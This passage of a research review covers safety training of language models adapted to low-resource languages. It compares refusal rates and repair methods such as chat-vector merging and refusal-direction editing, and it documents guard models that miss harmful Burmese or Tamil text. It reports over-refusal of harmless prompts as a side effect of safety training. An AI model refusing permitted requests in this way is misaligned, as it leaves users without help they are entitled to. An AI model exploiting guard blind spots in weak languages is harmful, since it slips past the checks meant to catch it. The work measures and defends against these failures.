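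The safe-response rates understate the differences because they include harmless prompts, to which nearly any reply is safe. If all the unsafe replies to the 600 general prompts came from the 349 harmful ones, the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe reply in Southeast Asian languages fell from about 28% to 10% for Llama and rose from about 14% to 17% for Gemma 2. The increase for Gemma 2 is small enough that a different set of prompts might reverse it.

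Better command of the languages can explain only part of Llama's improvement. If the previous section's account of weakly triggered refusals is right, refusals should improve as a model comes to process a language more like English. The gap between English and the other languages did shrink, from 7.3 percentage points to 2.1. But the rate also rose by 5.4 points in English, which Llama already handled well. Something else in SEA-LION's training, perhaps the new example conversations or the preference stage, probably made its answers safer in general.

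Llama also had more room to improve, because it had the lowest starting rate of the three upstream models on general prompts in Southeast Asian languages. Gemma 3 had the highest. This pattern is only suggestive, since there are just three pairs and they also differ in size and version. The Llama version in the table has 70 billion parameters, and its training may have differed from the recipe Ng and colleagues published for the smaller models.

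### How far to trust these comparisons

AI Singapore makes SEA-LION and helped make the benchmark. Two of the benchmark's five authors, Ngui and Limkonchotiwat, also co-wrote the SEA-LION paper. This overlap is a reason to want outside confirmation, particularly for the cultural prompts, where the researchers decided what counted as harmful. They had less scope to favour their own model on the general prompts, because other teams wrote the originals and a guard model from Meta judged the replies.

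Tasawong and colleagues used one judge for the cultural prompts in English and another for those in other languages, so the lower rates outside English may partly reflect a stricter judge. The second judge was Gemma 3, which graded its own replies and those of a model built on it.

The safe-response rate counts refusals, careful answers and incoherent replies together, so it doesn't show how often each model declined to answer. The researchers also published a "responsive rate", the share of replies that were not refusals, but the SEA-LION figures are unusable because they almost certainly contain a copying error. Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.3-70B and the Gemma-based SEA-LION v3 have identical rates, to the decimal, in all six conditions. So do two other SEA-LION models that differ in size and base model family.

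The published results therefore can't show whether SEA-LION's Llama version became safer by refusing more harmful requests, answering them more carefully, or refusing more requests of every kind. The ten-point gain would be much less welcome to a school or clinic if it came from refusing more requests of every kind.

### An outside test in Indonesian

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers in Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, tested several regional models independently of AI Singapore. The researchers wrote or adapted 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian. Of these, 1,472 came from English safety tests, which a native speaker edited to fit local life, for example by replacing American names and a reference to social security numbers. The other 1,042 concern Indonesian matters, including ethnic stereotypes, religious insults, disputed history and separatism.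 Native speakers also checked versions of 500 prompts in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau.

GPT-4o judged the replies by answering a list of yes-or-no questions for each type of harm, and a reply counted as unsafe if any answer was "yes". The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies. The first column covers the 2,014 prompts that the researchers did not translate, and the others cover parallel versions of the remaining 500. A dash means the researchers did not test the model in that language, usually because the model does not officially support it.

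| Model | Main set, formal | Parallel set, formal | Colloquial | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | – | – |
| SeaLLMs-v3-7B | 8.5 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – |
| SEA-LION v3 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| SahabatAI | 19.3 | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.1 | 15.0 | 18.2 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4 | 19.8 | 19.8 | – | – |
| Sailor2-8B | 36.7 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 |

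It is unclear which SEA-LION model was tested, because the results list the 9-billion-parameter version built on Gemma, but a footnote names the 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama. The model gave unsafe replies to 13.3% of prompts. If it was the Gemma version, that is more than twice the rate of Google's chat model (5.2%), but if it was the Llama version, it is little more than half the rate of Meta's (24.4%).

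Either reading fits the direction of AI Singapore's results on general prompts, where the Llama version of SEA-LION was safer than the model it was built on and the Gemma 2 version was slightly less safe. The Gemma reading would fit the cultural results less well, because SEA-LION did better than Gemma 2 on cultural prompts and about two-fifths of the Indonesian prompts concern local matters.

SahabatAI, an Indonesian model built on Gemma 2 through continued pretraining, allows a clearer comparison. It gave unsafe replies to 19.3% of the main set, nearly four times the rate of Google's chat model. This does not show that continued pretraining removed refusals, because SahabatAI's developers may have started from the base model, as teams using this method usually do. In that case, the weights they trained never had Google's safety training, and the result would show that their own instruction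 tuning did not replace it.

SeaLLMs, another Southeast Asian family, had a lower unsafe rate than Llama and Qwen2.5, so a model made for the region is not necessarily less safe than a general one. Sailor2, which is built on Qwen2.5, had the highest rate.

#### Javanese and Sundanese

The largest gap within a model was between Indonesian and the smaller local languages. SEA-LION gave unsafe replies to 11.0% of the prompts in formal Indonesian and 25.0% of the same prompts in Javanese. Native speakers corrected the translations, so differences in subject matter can't explain the gap. For SahabatAI, the rate was 13.6% in formal Indonesian and 34.8% in Sundanese.

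GPT-4o had a smaller gap, with rates of 9.2% in formal Indonesian, 11.0% in Javanese and 11.6% in Sundanese, although it also judged the replies and may have favoured its own.

The researchers did not test Llama or Gemma in Javanese, so it is unclear whether SEA-LION's training made the model more or less safe in that language. The upstream models might have given fewer unsafe replies only because they understood less Javanese. When a regional developer adds Javanese, the model becomes useful to people who could not easily use it before. For them, the absolute rate of one unsafe reply for every four risky prompts matters more than a comparison with the upstream model, which may not be very informative.

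#### What counts as unsafe

The unsafe replies in this test vary greatly in seriousness. Azmi and colleagues expect a model not to present the supernatural as scientifically proven, to say that disputed history has several interpretations, and to refuse to argue for regional separatism. Some readers would consider a reply that argues for separatism legitimate political speech, while almost everyone would object to a reply that helps someone commit a crime.

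In formal Indonesian, Sailor2 gave unsafe replies to 57 of the 123 prompts on local sensitivities and to 39 of the 125 on malicious uses, which include illegal activities and disinformation. A team deciding whether to deploy SEA-LION or SahabatAI would need the same breakdown, because either kind of prompt could account for most of a model's unsafe replies.

#### Adding refusals afterwards

Azmi and colleagues then gave Sailor2 additional safety training. They used LoRA for one pass through 2,014 harmful prompts in formal Indonesian, each paired with a safe reply from GPT-4o. These are the numbers of unsafe replies to the 500 parallel prompts:

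| Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 201 | 35 |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 164 | 29 |
| Javanese | 196 | 45 |
| Sundanese | 178 | 45 |

The improvement carried over to Javanese and Sundanese, although none of the training examples were in those languages. Sailor2 already supported both, and both are related to Indonesian, so the improvement may not carry over to a language the model barely supports. The model's accuracy on six Indonesian tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than one percentage point.

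The result probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the training and test prompts came from the same collection, and many of the local ones are machine-written variations on the same 321 handwritten examples. The researchers also did not test harmless prompts that look dangerous, so Sailor2 may have started refusing those too. Still, unsafe replies to the malicious-use prompts in formal Indonesian fell from 39 to one, which shows that a regional model's weak refusals can result from missing safety examples rather than a lasting effect of language training.

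### Recognising harmful text is different from refusing

AI Singapore's own leaderboard includes a safety score. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which a model labels texts in Filipino, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese as toxic or not. Most of these texts come from existing collections of hate speech and abusive posts. The score doesn't measure whether a model would write an abusive post if a user asked for one.

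The updated leaderboard also asks models to identify harmful prompts and replies from SEA-SafeguardBench. AI Singapore used it in September 2026 to test SEA-LION v4.8, which it built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models. The two sizes have 30 and 120 billion parameters. These are the safety scores, where zero means roughly no better than guessing:

| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano → SEA-LION 30B | Nemotron 3 Super → SEA-LION 120B |
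|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 10.2 |
| Filipino | 32.8 → 37.9 | 45.2 → 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 54.4 → 46.1 | 55.2 → 49.3 |
| Malay | 27.3 → 24.6 | 21.4 → 34.7 |
| Tamil | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 65.6 |
| Thai | 56.7 → 45.8 | 30.4 → 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 40.5 → 48.8 | 47.4 → 47.5 |

The safety scores rise in some languages and fall in others. The large gain in Tamil probably comes from better comprehension, since a model must understand Tamil to identify harmful prompts in it. The larger model's Tamil score on the leaderboard's language understanding tests rose from 17.9 to 80.0. Comprehension doesn't explain the fall in Indonesian, where the same model's understanding score rose from 63.4 to 77.9.

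A rise or fall in this score does not mean that the model refuses more or less often. For example, Tasawong and colleagues found that SEA-LION v4 was very slightly better than Gemma 3 at classifying prompts and replies as harmful, but its own replies were safe slightly less often, at an average of 89.2% compared with 90.2% for Gemma 3.

AI Singapore's training of v4.8 could have taught it to refuse harmful requests. After continued pretraining, the model generated replies to prompts, and a much larger Nemotron model assessed each token, showing which continuations it would have been more likely to produce. The smaller model can learn to refuse this way, but only if the training prompts include harmful ones that the larger model would refuse. AI Singapore describes the prompts as instruction-following examples and doesn't mention a safety set. It also merged the trained models with Nvidia's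 chat models, which could have added refusals too. Only testing v4.8's replies to harmful prompts would show how well either method worked.

A deployer could also put a separate filter in front of the model. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, 2026) introduces a family of guard models for Southeast Asian cultures.

### Jais: safety training from scratch

In 2023, a group in the United Arab Emirates and its American hardware partner trained the first Jais model, with 13 billion parameters, on Arabic, English and code. They trained it from scratch, so it inherited no refusals from another developer's model. The group included safe answers to risky prompts in the instruction-tuning data. It also described protections outside the weights, including a safety-oriented system prompt and filters for hate speech and banned words. Someone who downloads only the weights does not get these outside protections, as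 with the filter on the Tajik chatbot.

The group's original comparisons with other models covered knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias. Truthfulness and bias are part of safety in a broad sense, but a model can do well on both and still give dangerous instructions when asked.

In 2024 the Jais team also released models adapted from Llama 2. It started from Meta's base models, not Llama 2 Chat, added Arabic tokens to the vocabulary, continued pretraining and then tuned the models to follow instructions. The rate of harmful answers that Qi and colleagues measured in Llama 2 Chat, under 1%, is therefore the wrong baseline for these models. If an adapted Jais model complied with more harmful requests than Llama 2 Chat, that would reflect the difference between the two teams' safety training, not a loss during Arabic training. Jais 2, released in December 2025, was again trained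 from scratch.

Ashraf and colleagues published an independent Arabic safety test in 2025. Its 5,799 questions include direct requests for harmful content, disguised ones, and harmless questions that contain sensitive words. The harmless questions can be used to detect over-refusal, which the Indonesian test can't measure. The researchers compared five Arabic-centred and multilingual models and found large differences in safety between them.

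They also judged replies on controversial topics from the viewpoints of a government and its opposition. A model that declines to criticise a ruler might look safe to the government and biased to the opposition. The Indonesian test uses a single position on separatism, so a regional model's score depends partly on whether its answers match that position. A developer that publishes one national safety score also chooses a single position, whether or not it explains the choice.

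### Aya: one method for many languages

Cohere's research lab released Aya 101 in 2024, after fine-tuning mT5 to follow instructions in 101 languages. Like the first Jais model, Aya 101 was not built from a safety-trained chat model, so the lab had to train it to refuse harmful requests.

The lab had the model produce its own safety examples. It first placed an instruction to respond safely before harmful prompts in several languages, which made the model more likely to refuse. It then trained the model on those refusals paired with the prompts alone, so that the model would refuse without the instruction. In the lab's tests, human reviewers found 78–89% fewer harmful answers after this training.

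That is a large reduction, and the method is attractive for languages without safety datasets because it needs no handwritten refusals. However, the model must understand the prompts well enough to refuse them sensibly. This is a concern for Aya 101 in Yoruba, where Anyanwu and colleagues found that it understood few of the prompts. Much of its apparent safety in Yoruba therefore probably came from failing to understand them.

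The lab later paid more attention to local harms. For its Aya red-teaming dataset, speakers of Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish wrote harmful prompts and marked each as global or local. People nearly anywhere would recognise a global harm, such as instructions for violence. Recognising a local harm, such as a slur that outsiders would not notice, takes knowledge of a particular culture or history.

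The lab used these prompts to train a newer model, Aya 23 with 8 billion parameters, and cut its harmful answers by roughly half. The model already handled most of the eight languages well, and none is in the three lowest classes of the scale by Joshi and colleagues. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can cover local harms in several languages at once, but weaker evidence about Yoruba or Twi, where a model may not understand the prompt.

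### What smaller projects publish

Projects with fewer resources tend to publish much less about safety. Azmi and colleagues report that Cendol, a family of Indonesian models, had a safety set of only 187 examples, which its developers did not release. The developers tested Cendol on translated English benchmarks for truthfulness and toxicity. Soro's developers published accuracy on Tajik tests and described an output filter. The developers of InkubaLM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model for five African languages, published results on tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, which do not measure refusals.

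Weak general ability can also make a safety test impossible. Azmi and colleagues left out Cendol and Komodo, another Indonesian model, because the models' replies to the prompts were too poor to evaluate. A later version of either model that answers coherently will need its own safety test.

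## Can safety be kept or restored during language training?

Developers can often keep or restore much of a model's safety behavior, sometimes with little extra work. For low-resource languages, the best evidence is for merging the original chat model back into the fine-tuned one, which raised the share of safe replies in Basque, Welsh and Swahili by 48 to 65 percentage points. But few studies check whether a repaired model also refuses harmless requests, and one attempt to teach refusals in ten languages made models less safe.

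| Remedy | What a team needs | Least-resourced languages tested | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging in the chat model | Upstream base and chat models, plain text in the language | Basque, Welsh, Swahili, Chichewa, Māori | Not tested |
| Mixing in safety examples | Harmful prompts with safe replies, often a few thousand | Javanese, Sundanese | Refusals rise slightly or a lot, depending on the model |
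| Imitating a safer model | About 28,000 prompts and the safer model's replies | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | Tests cover only harmful prompts and maths |
| Sparse weight editing | A small set of translated prompts | Bengali, Hebrew | Main tests cover only maths and knowledge |
| Restoring the refusal direction | The original chat model, harmful and harmless prompts | None | Refusals change by −0.8 to +1.3 points |

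### Adding the upstream developer's training back

The simplest form of merging comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*. They take the difference between the original chat model and the original base model, which they call the chat vector, and add it to a base model that has been through continued pretraining in a new language:

adapted model = continued-pretrained base + (original chat model − original base)

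The sum is calculated separately for each weight. If a weight is 0.50 in the original base model, 0.58 in the chat model and 0.47 after language training, its new value is 0.47 + (0.58 − 0.50) = 0.55. This step requires both the base and chat models, but no training or example conversations. For one model with a changed vocabulary, the researchers had to leave the layers that convert words to numbers and back out of the sum.

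They tested the method on a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which they had trained on Traditional Chinese text. These are the percentages of unsafe replies to 200 prompts of each type, with the share of replies in Chinese in the last row:

| Type of prompt | Instruction tuning only | Same training, starting from the chat model | Chat vector only | Instruction tuning and chat vector |
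|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 66.0 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Discrimination | 24.0 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Crime | 37.5 | 14.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Physical harm | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Mental health | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Privacy and property | 15.5 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Ethics | 4.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| *Replies in Chinese* | 99.9 | 99.9 | 62.6 | 100 |

The chat vector made the model much safer where it had been least safe, but used alone it also made the model often answer in English again. With another Chinese model, only 20.9% of replies were in Chinese. Halving the vector's strength restored the Chinese replies but raised unsafe replies to the insult prompts from 2.5% to 47.5%. When that model also had instruction tuning, the half-strength vector left it both safe and fluent in Chinese, so training on example conversations is still useful.

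Chinese has plenty of text. Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025), in *DIPLomA*, applied the same formula to Llama-3.1-8B in Basque and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on 261,000 translated conversations, mixed with some English ones. Native speakers judged the Basque replies, and GPT-4o judged the English ones. The table gives percentages:

| Model | Safe replies in Basque | Safe replies in English | Well-written Basque |
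|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 7 | 94 | 37 |
| Chat model, fine-tuned on the conversations | 23 | 90 | 58 |
| Basque-trained base model, fine-tuned on the conversations | 5 | 15 | 76 |
| Basque-trained base model plus chat vector | 55 | 94 | 79 |

The third row shows the danger of starting from a base model. The model learnt good Basque and how to hold a conversation, but training on conversations didn't teach it to refuse harmful requests in either language. Adding the chat vector produced refusals without any Basque safety data.

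The safety score in Basque may have risen partly because the model's replies became more coherent. The judging instructions had a separate label for replies too garbled to assess, so if the score counts only replies labelled safe, garbled replies lower it. Even after merging, 45 of the 100 harmful Basque prompts did not get a safe reply, compared with six in English.

In Welsh, safe replies rose from 21% to 86%, and in Swahili from 26% to 79%, although these tests used machine-translated prompts and GPT-4o was the only judge. Within the Llama family, smaller models gained less. By GPT-4o's scoring, merged models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters gave safe Basque replies to 21%, 44% and 62% of prompts, respectively. But a merged Gemma model with 2 billion parameters reached 85%, so the choice of upstream model can matter more than its size.

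The language training takes the most computing time, just under three days on eight data-centre processors for each 8-billion-parameter model. Sarasua and colleagues used about 390 to 530 million words per language and made one-fifth of the training mix English. When they left the English out, the share of safe replies in English fell from 94% to 72%, and the model could follow few English instructions.

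Teams also have to decide how much of the chat vector to add. Native speakers rated 88% of the Basque replies well written at 60% strength, compared with 79% at full strength. The paper gives no safety score for the weaker setting, so a team that tunes for fluency could make the model refuse fewer harmful requests without noticing.

Zamir and colleagues made this kind of choice for Chichewa. Their final model is 40% upstream chat model and 60% language expert, the mix with the best average ability in English and Chichewa. They compared bias and toxicity before and after merging. These are the scores for the models with 4 billion parameters:

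| Test | Original Gemma | Chichewa expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding social bias (higher is better) | 59.3 | 48.7 | 54.3 |
| Recognising toxic statements (higher is better) | 81.5 | 42.5 | 77.6 |
| Producing toxic text (lower is better) | 0.35 | 4.79 | 1.44 |

Merging restored much of what the model had lost in Chichewa training, and results for the Māori model were similar. But all three tests were in English, and none measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The researchers think merging alone is unlikely to guarantee multilingual safety. They recommend safety data that reflects local norms, and guard models for individual languages or small language families. AI Singapore also used merging in SEA-LION v4.8, but its published safety scores don't measure refusals either.

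### Mixing safety examples into the training data

A team with example conversations can add harmful prompts paired with safe replies to its training data. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested this in English in *SafeMERGE*. Training Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics raised its share of harmful answers from 11.3% to 28.3%, but only to 12.5% when the training data included safety examples. The same approach barely helped Llama 2 on biomedical questions, cutting the share from 12.5% to 12.2%, still far above the original 5.0%.

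Nobody has established a minimum number of safety examples for a low-resource language. Azmi and colleagues got large improvements in Indonesian with 2,014. Safety examples made up about 5% of the data in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025), while the dedicated safety set for Apertus 1.5 made up only 0.4% of its data. The translation paper also offers a way around language models' refusal to translate some harmful prompts. A guard model picks out the unsafe examples, and ordinary translation software, which does not usually refuse, translates them.

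Studies differ on whether the safety examples need to be in the target language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 12 European languages, found that English safety training does not reliably carry over to other languages and that smaller models may need balanced data in several languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety data in well-resourced languages was not reliably enough without examples in less-resourced ones. But when Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on refusals in many languages, the models improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included. The improvement in the Indonesian study also spread to Javanese and Sundanese.

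These results are compatible if refusals learned from a mix of languages carry over to new languages better than refusals learned from English alone. A team with no safety data in its own language could therefore start with safety data in several other languages, preferably including a related one. That probably won't help much if the model barely understands the target language.

Safety examples can also make a model refuse harmless prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues included answers to harmless prompts in their training mix to prevent this, but over-refusal still rose slightly in Apertus and substantially in Olmo, which had rarely refused such prompts before. A second stage of preference training on the model's own replies lowered over-refusal and kept harmful answers rare. The training somewhat reduced general ability, mostly in mathematics.

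### When teaching refusals made models less safe

The distillation study by Zhang and colleagues tried to teach refusals by having models imitate OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe replies to only 3.1% of the MultiJail prompts. All three models gave more unsafe replies after training on its answers. When the researchers kept only its simple refusals, two of the three became safer than they had been at the start:

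| Model | Unsafe replies before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals | Maths accuracy (before → all answers → simple refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% → 62.6% → 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% → 53.0% → 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% → 87.5% → 87.7% |

Repeat runs with different random seeds confirmed the damage to Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's small rise in unsafe replies could be chance. Unsafe replies also rose in larger models, by 8.4 percentage points in Llama-2-13B, 6.8 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 in Qwen3-14B. Training all of Gemma-2-2B's weights raised its rate of unsafe replies to 19.8%, almost as high as with LoRA.

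The researchers suggest three causes that probably compounded one another. They consider the most important to be forgetting, in which the new training erased some of the models' earlier safety training. The models may also have copied and magnified o1-mini's mistakes. Finally, about a third of o1-mini's answers were what the researchers call "boundary" examples. These answers are safe but engage with a dangerous subject, for instance by discussing controversial history or explaining which of several options is unsafe. A smaller model might learn from them to engage with such subjects without learning where to stop.

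The improvement after filtering suggests that the boundary examples caused much of the safety loss. But the filter also removed more than two-fifths of the examples, so part of the improvement may come from less training. A model trained only on short refusals may also refuse more harmless requests, which MultiJail does not test.

In Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the training data, Qwen gave more unsafe replies as it became more coherent, while Llama's unsafe replies fell by 2 to 3 points. But Llama's average across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese barely changed, which implies a rise of roughly 5 to 7 points in Bengali, the only one of the three it was trained on. Including a language in the training data therefore did not prevent unsafe replies in that language from increasing. The filtered results are overall rates, so they don't show whether filtering helped in Swahili or Javanese.

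*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also takes its prompts from XSafety, but doesn't use answers from another model. This may disrupt the model less, as it did when Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers.

### Repairing a model after training

Other methods leave the language training unchanged and try to restore safety afterward. In SafeMERGE, Djuhera and colleagues train a second set of LoRA matrices on safe replies to harmful prompts, using between 100 and 2,500 examples in their tests. They then compare each layer of the fine-tuned model with the difference between the upstream base and chat models, and blend in the safe matrices only where the layer deviates too far from that difference. This merging step can run on a CPU. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the method cut harmful answers from 28.3% to 8.8% without reducing accuracy, but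 the researchers did not test models adapted to a new language.

#### Sparse weight editing

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, aim directly at the gap between languages. They find a small set of "safety neurons", units in the network that react differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They then calculate a change to the weights, ΔW, that makes these units react to harmful prompts in other languages more as they do in English. The calculation finds the ΔW that minimises

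‖X_harmful ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_harmless ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

where each X holds the network's internal values for a set of prompts, and D is the gap between the units' current reactions and the English ones. The first term closes the gap, the second keeps reactions to harmless prompts the same, and the third keeps the change small. γ and λ set how much the last two matter. A further limit keeps the change simple enough to calculate from few examples. The solution comes from a single calculation, with no training run.

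These are the numbers of unsafe replies to 313 harmful prompts:

| Model | Bengali, before → after | Hebrew, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

Mathematics and knowledge scores barely changed in these models, but many Bengali replies remained unsafe, and both Llama models got slightly worse in Hebrew. Multilingual preference training worked better for Qwen, leaving 25 unsafe Bengali replies, and combining the two methods left 11. When Liang and colleagues left out one component of their editing setup for the smallest Llama, its unsafe replies rose from 28% to 69% and the model could no longer do mathematics.

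They edited chat models as released, not models that a local team had adapted. Bengali and Hebrew also have far more text than a language like Twi, for which a team might struggle even to translate the prompts well.

#### Restoring the refusal direction

The newest method, from November 2026, uses the refusal direction of the original chat model. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, strengthen this direction in the fine-tuned model's weights, but only within the part of each weight matrix that is most active on harmful prompts. They tested models that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law and finance. The table shows harmful answers to dangerous prompts in each model's own subject, and the change in refusals of 1,000 harmless prompts:

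| Model | Harmful answers, before → after | Change in refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 points |

On the same models, SafeMERGE raised refusals of harmless prompts by 11 to 19 points, a drawback that its developers' tests of general ability would not reveal. These prompts were everyday instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how the models treat innocent requests that sound dangerous. The models mostly kept their general ability, although the Gemma finance model lost five points on a test of yes-or-no questions. The researchers did not test any low-resource language.

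The mathematics gives a reason to doubt that the method would work in one. If h is a layer's output and r is the refusal direction, the edit changes the output to

h + βr, with β = α(r · Πh)

where α sets the strength and Π keeps only the part of the output associated with harmful prompts. The edit amplifies a refusal signal that is already there. If a harmful prompt produces almost none, β is close to zero and little changes. Oppong and colleagues found that the English refusal signal was nearly absent for harmful prompts in Twi, so the method might bring back English refusals that a model lost during language training but would probably not create refusals in Twi. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* proposes another repair, which adjusts hidden states as the model runs, and warns that it does not replace multilingual safety training.

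## Can automated safety judges be trusted in low-resource languages?

Automated judges often miss harmful text in low-resource languages that they would catch in English, so a model can look safe simply because the judge works poorly in that language. To measure this error, a team needs native speakers to label some of the model's answers. The team can also use a few hundred labels to correct for the error, but the correction is useful only if the judge is already reasonably accurate.

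Teams have three main ways to score thousands of answers without reading them all. They can use a guard model, which is a classifier that only labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. They can give a general chat model written instructions on what counts as harmful and use it to judge the answers. Or they can translate the answers into English and then use either kind of judge.

### Guard models in Southeast Asian languages

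The table shows F1 scores for four of the systems that Tasawong and colleagues tested on the general prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench. F1 is high only when a system flags most of the harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful. A perfect score is 100, and a system that catches no harmful prompts scores 0.

| System | F1, English | F1, Burmese | Harmless Burmese prompts wrongly flagged |
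|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 84.1 | 69.2 | 10.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.8 | 8.2 | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 68.1 | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.5 | 79.9 | 28.7% |

OpenAI's service flagged none of the Burmese prompts, although more than half were harmful. GPT-OSS, a chat model used as a judge, kept most of its accuracy but wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless prompts.

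Some of these failures may come from a poorly chosen cut-off. A guard model outputs the probability that a text is harmful, and developers usually treat anything above 0.5 as harmful. For LlamaGuard-3 8B and a larger ShieldGemma, F1 peaked at a cut-off of about 0.1. ShieldGemma 2B scored harmful Burmese prompts above harmless ones more often than chance, so a lower cut-off would probably catch more of the harmful ones. OpenAI's service did no better than chance at this, so changing its cut-off would not help.

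Testing a chatbot requires judging its answers, which are harder to classify than prompts. LlamaGuard-3 8B had an F1 of 79.5 on English answers and 56.6 on Burmese ones. It wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless answers in both languages, so its lower score in Burmese comes from missing more harmful answers. The published figures imply that it caught about 73% of harmful answers in English and 44% in Burmese. LlamaGuard-3 8B also scored the answers to general prompts in the SEA-LION comparison, so its errors affect those results too.

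### Harms that depend on local norms

The guards performed fairly well on prompts that mention local festivals or public figures, as long as the intent was clear. They did much worse on the taboo prompts, which concern things people should not do in a particular country. Their average score for ranking harmful items above harmless ones was about 36 points lower than on the general set for prompts, and 21 points lower for answers.

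The figure for prompts exaggerates the problem. Harmful prompts made up 58% of the general set but only 22% of the taboo set, and this measure falls when harmful items are rarer, even if the judge is just as good. Harmful answers made up similar shares of the two sets (42% and 38%), so the 21-point fall for answers is better evidence of a real weakness.

Scores fell by almost the same amount in English, so language is not the main cause. LlamaGuard-3 8B had an average F1 of about 21 on taboo answers in English and 22 in the Southeast Asian languages. The researchers had added a rule that text must suit local tradition and regulation, which a guard model trained on general categories such as violence and fraud may never have learnt.

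It is also debatable how many of these were errors. The "sensitive" label includes every item on which the annotators had no clear majority. They agreed well on what was safe or harmful, but much less on what was sensitive, and less on answers than on prompts. The researchers counted sensitive answers as harmful when scoring the judges. About 85% of the taboo answers counted as harmful were sensitive ones, so many of LlamaGuard's misses were answers that local people might also have let through. Despite this uncertainty, the guards tended to assign sensitive items probabilities that rated them as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

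### Newer multilingual guards

The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from 2025, ranked answers better on average than any other system in the Southeast Asian benchmark. On general answers, it scored almost as high in the regional languages (89.8) as in English (91.3).

There is less evidence for individual low-resource languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for the major languages on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, but averages 30 others together. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard of 92.1 in English, 75.3 in Indonesian and 83.9 for the remaining languages. WildGuard, an older guard model, scored 93.9 in English and 37.5 for the remaining languages. Qwen3Guard could score very low in one of the remaining languages even though its average across them is 83.9.

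*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares two guard models with human labels, using 50 harmful prompts per language. Qwen Guard agreed with the humans on every Korean answer but only 70% of the Swahili ones. Gemma Guard agreed on 88% of the Korean answers and 64% of the Swahili ones. The annotators read the Swahili answers in Korean translation, so some of the disagreement may come from translation. With only 50 answers, Qwen Guard's true agreement in Swahili could be anywhere from about 55% to 80%.

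Other developers have trained guards for particular regions. Lemofouet and colleagues report that CultureGuard's training data covers nine languages, including Hindi and Thai, and that SEALGuard's also covers nine, with a focus on Southeast Asia. In its developers' tests, SEALGuard blocked far more harmful prompts than LlamaGuard. *IndicGuard* (2026) covers ten Indian languages and English. Its developers report better results than CultureGuard's and also tested it on six languages not in its training data, including Dogri and Konkani.

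A guard can transfer well to some new languages and badly to others. PolyGuard's training data covers 17 languages, and its accompanying benchmark includes only one from Southeast Asia. On answers in SEA-SafeguardBench, the smallest PolyGuard model had an F1 of 73.9 in English and 72.8 in Indonesian, but only 42.3 in Tamil and 22.1 in Burmese. A good result in Konkani, which is related to several of IndicGuard's training languages, is therefore little evidence of how well a guard would work in Twi.

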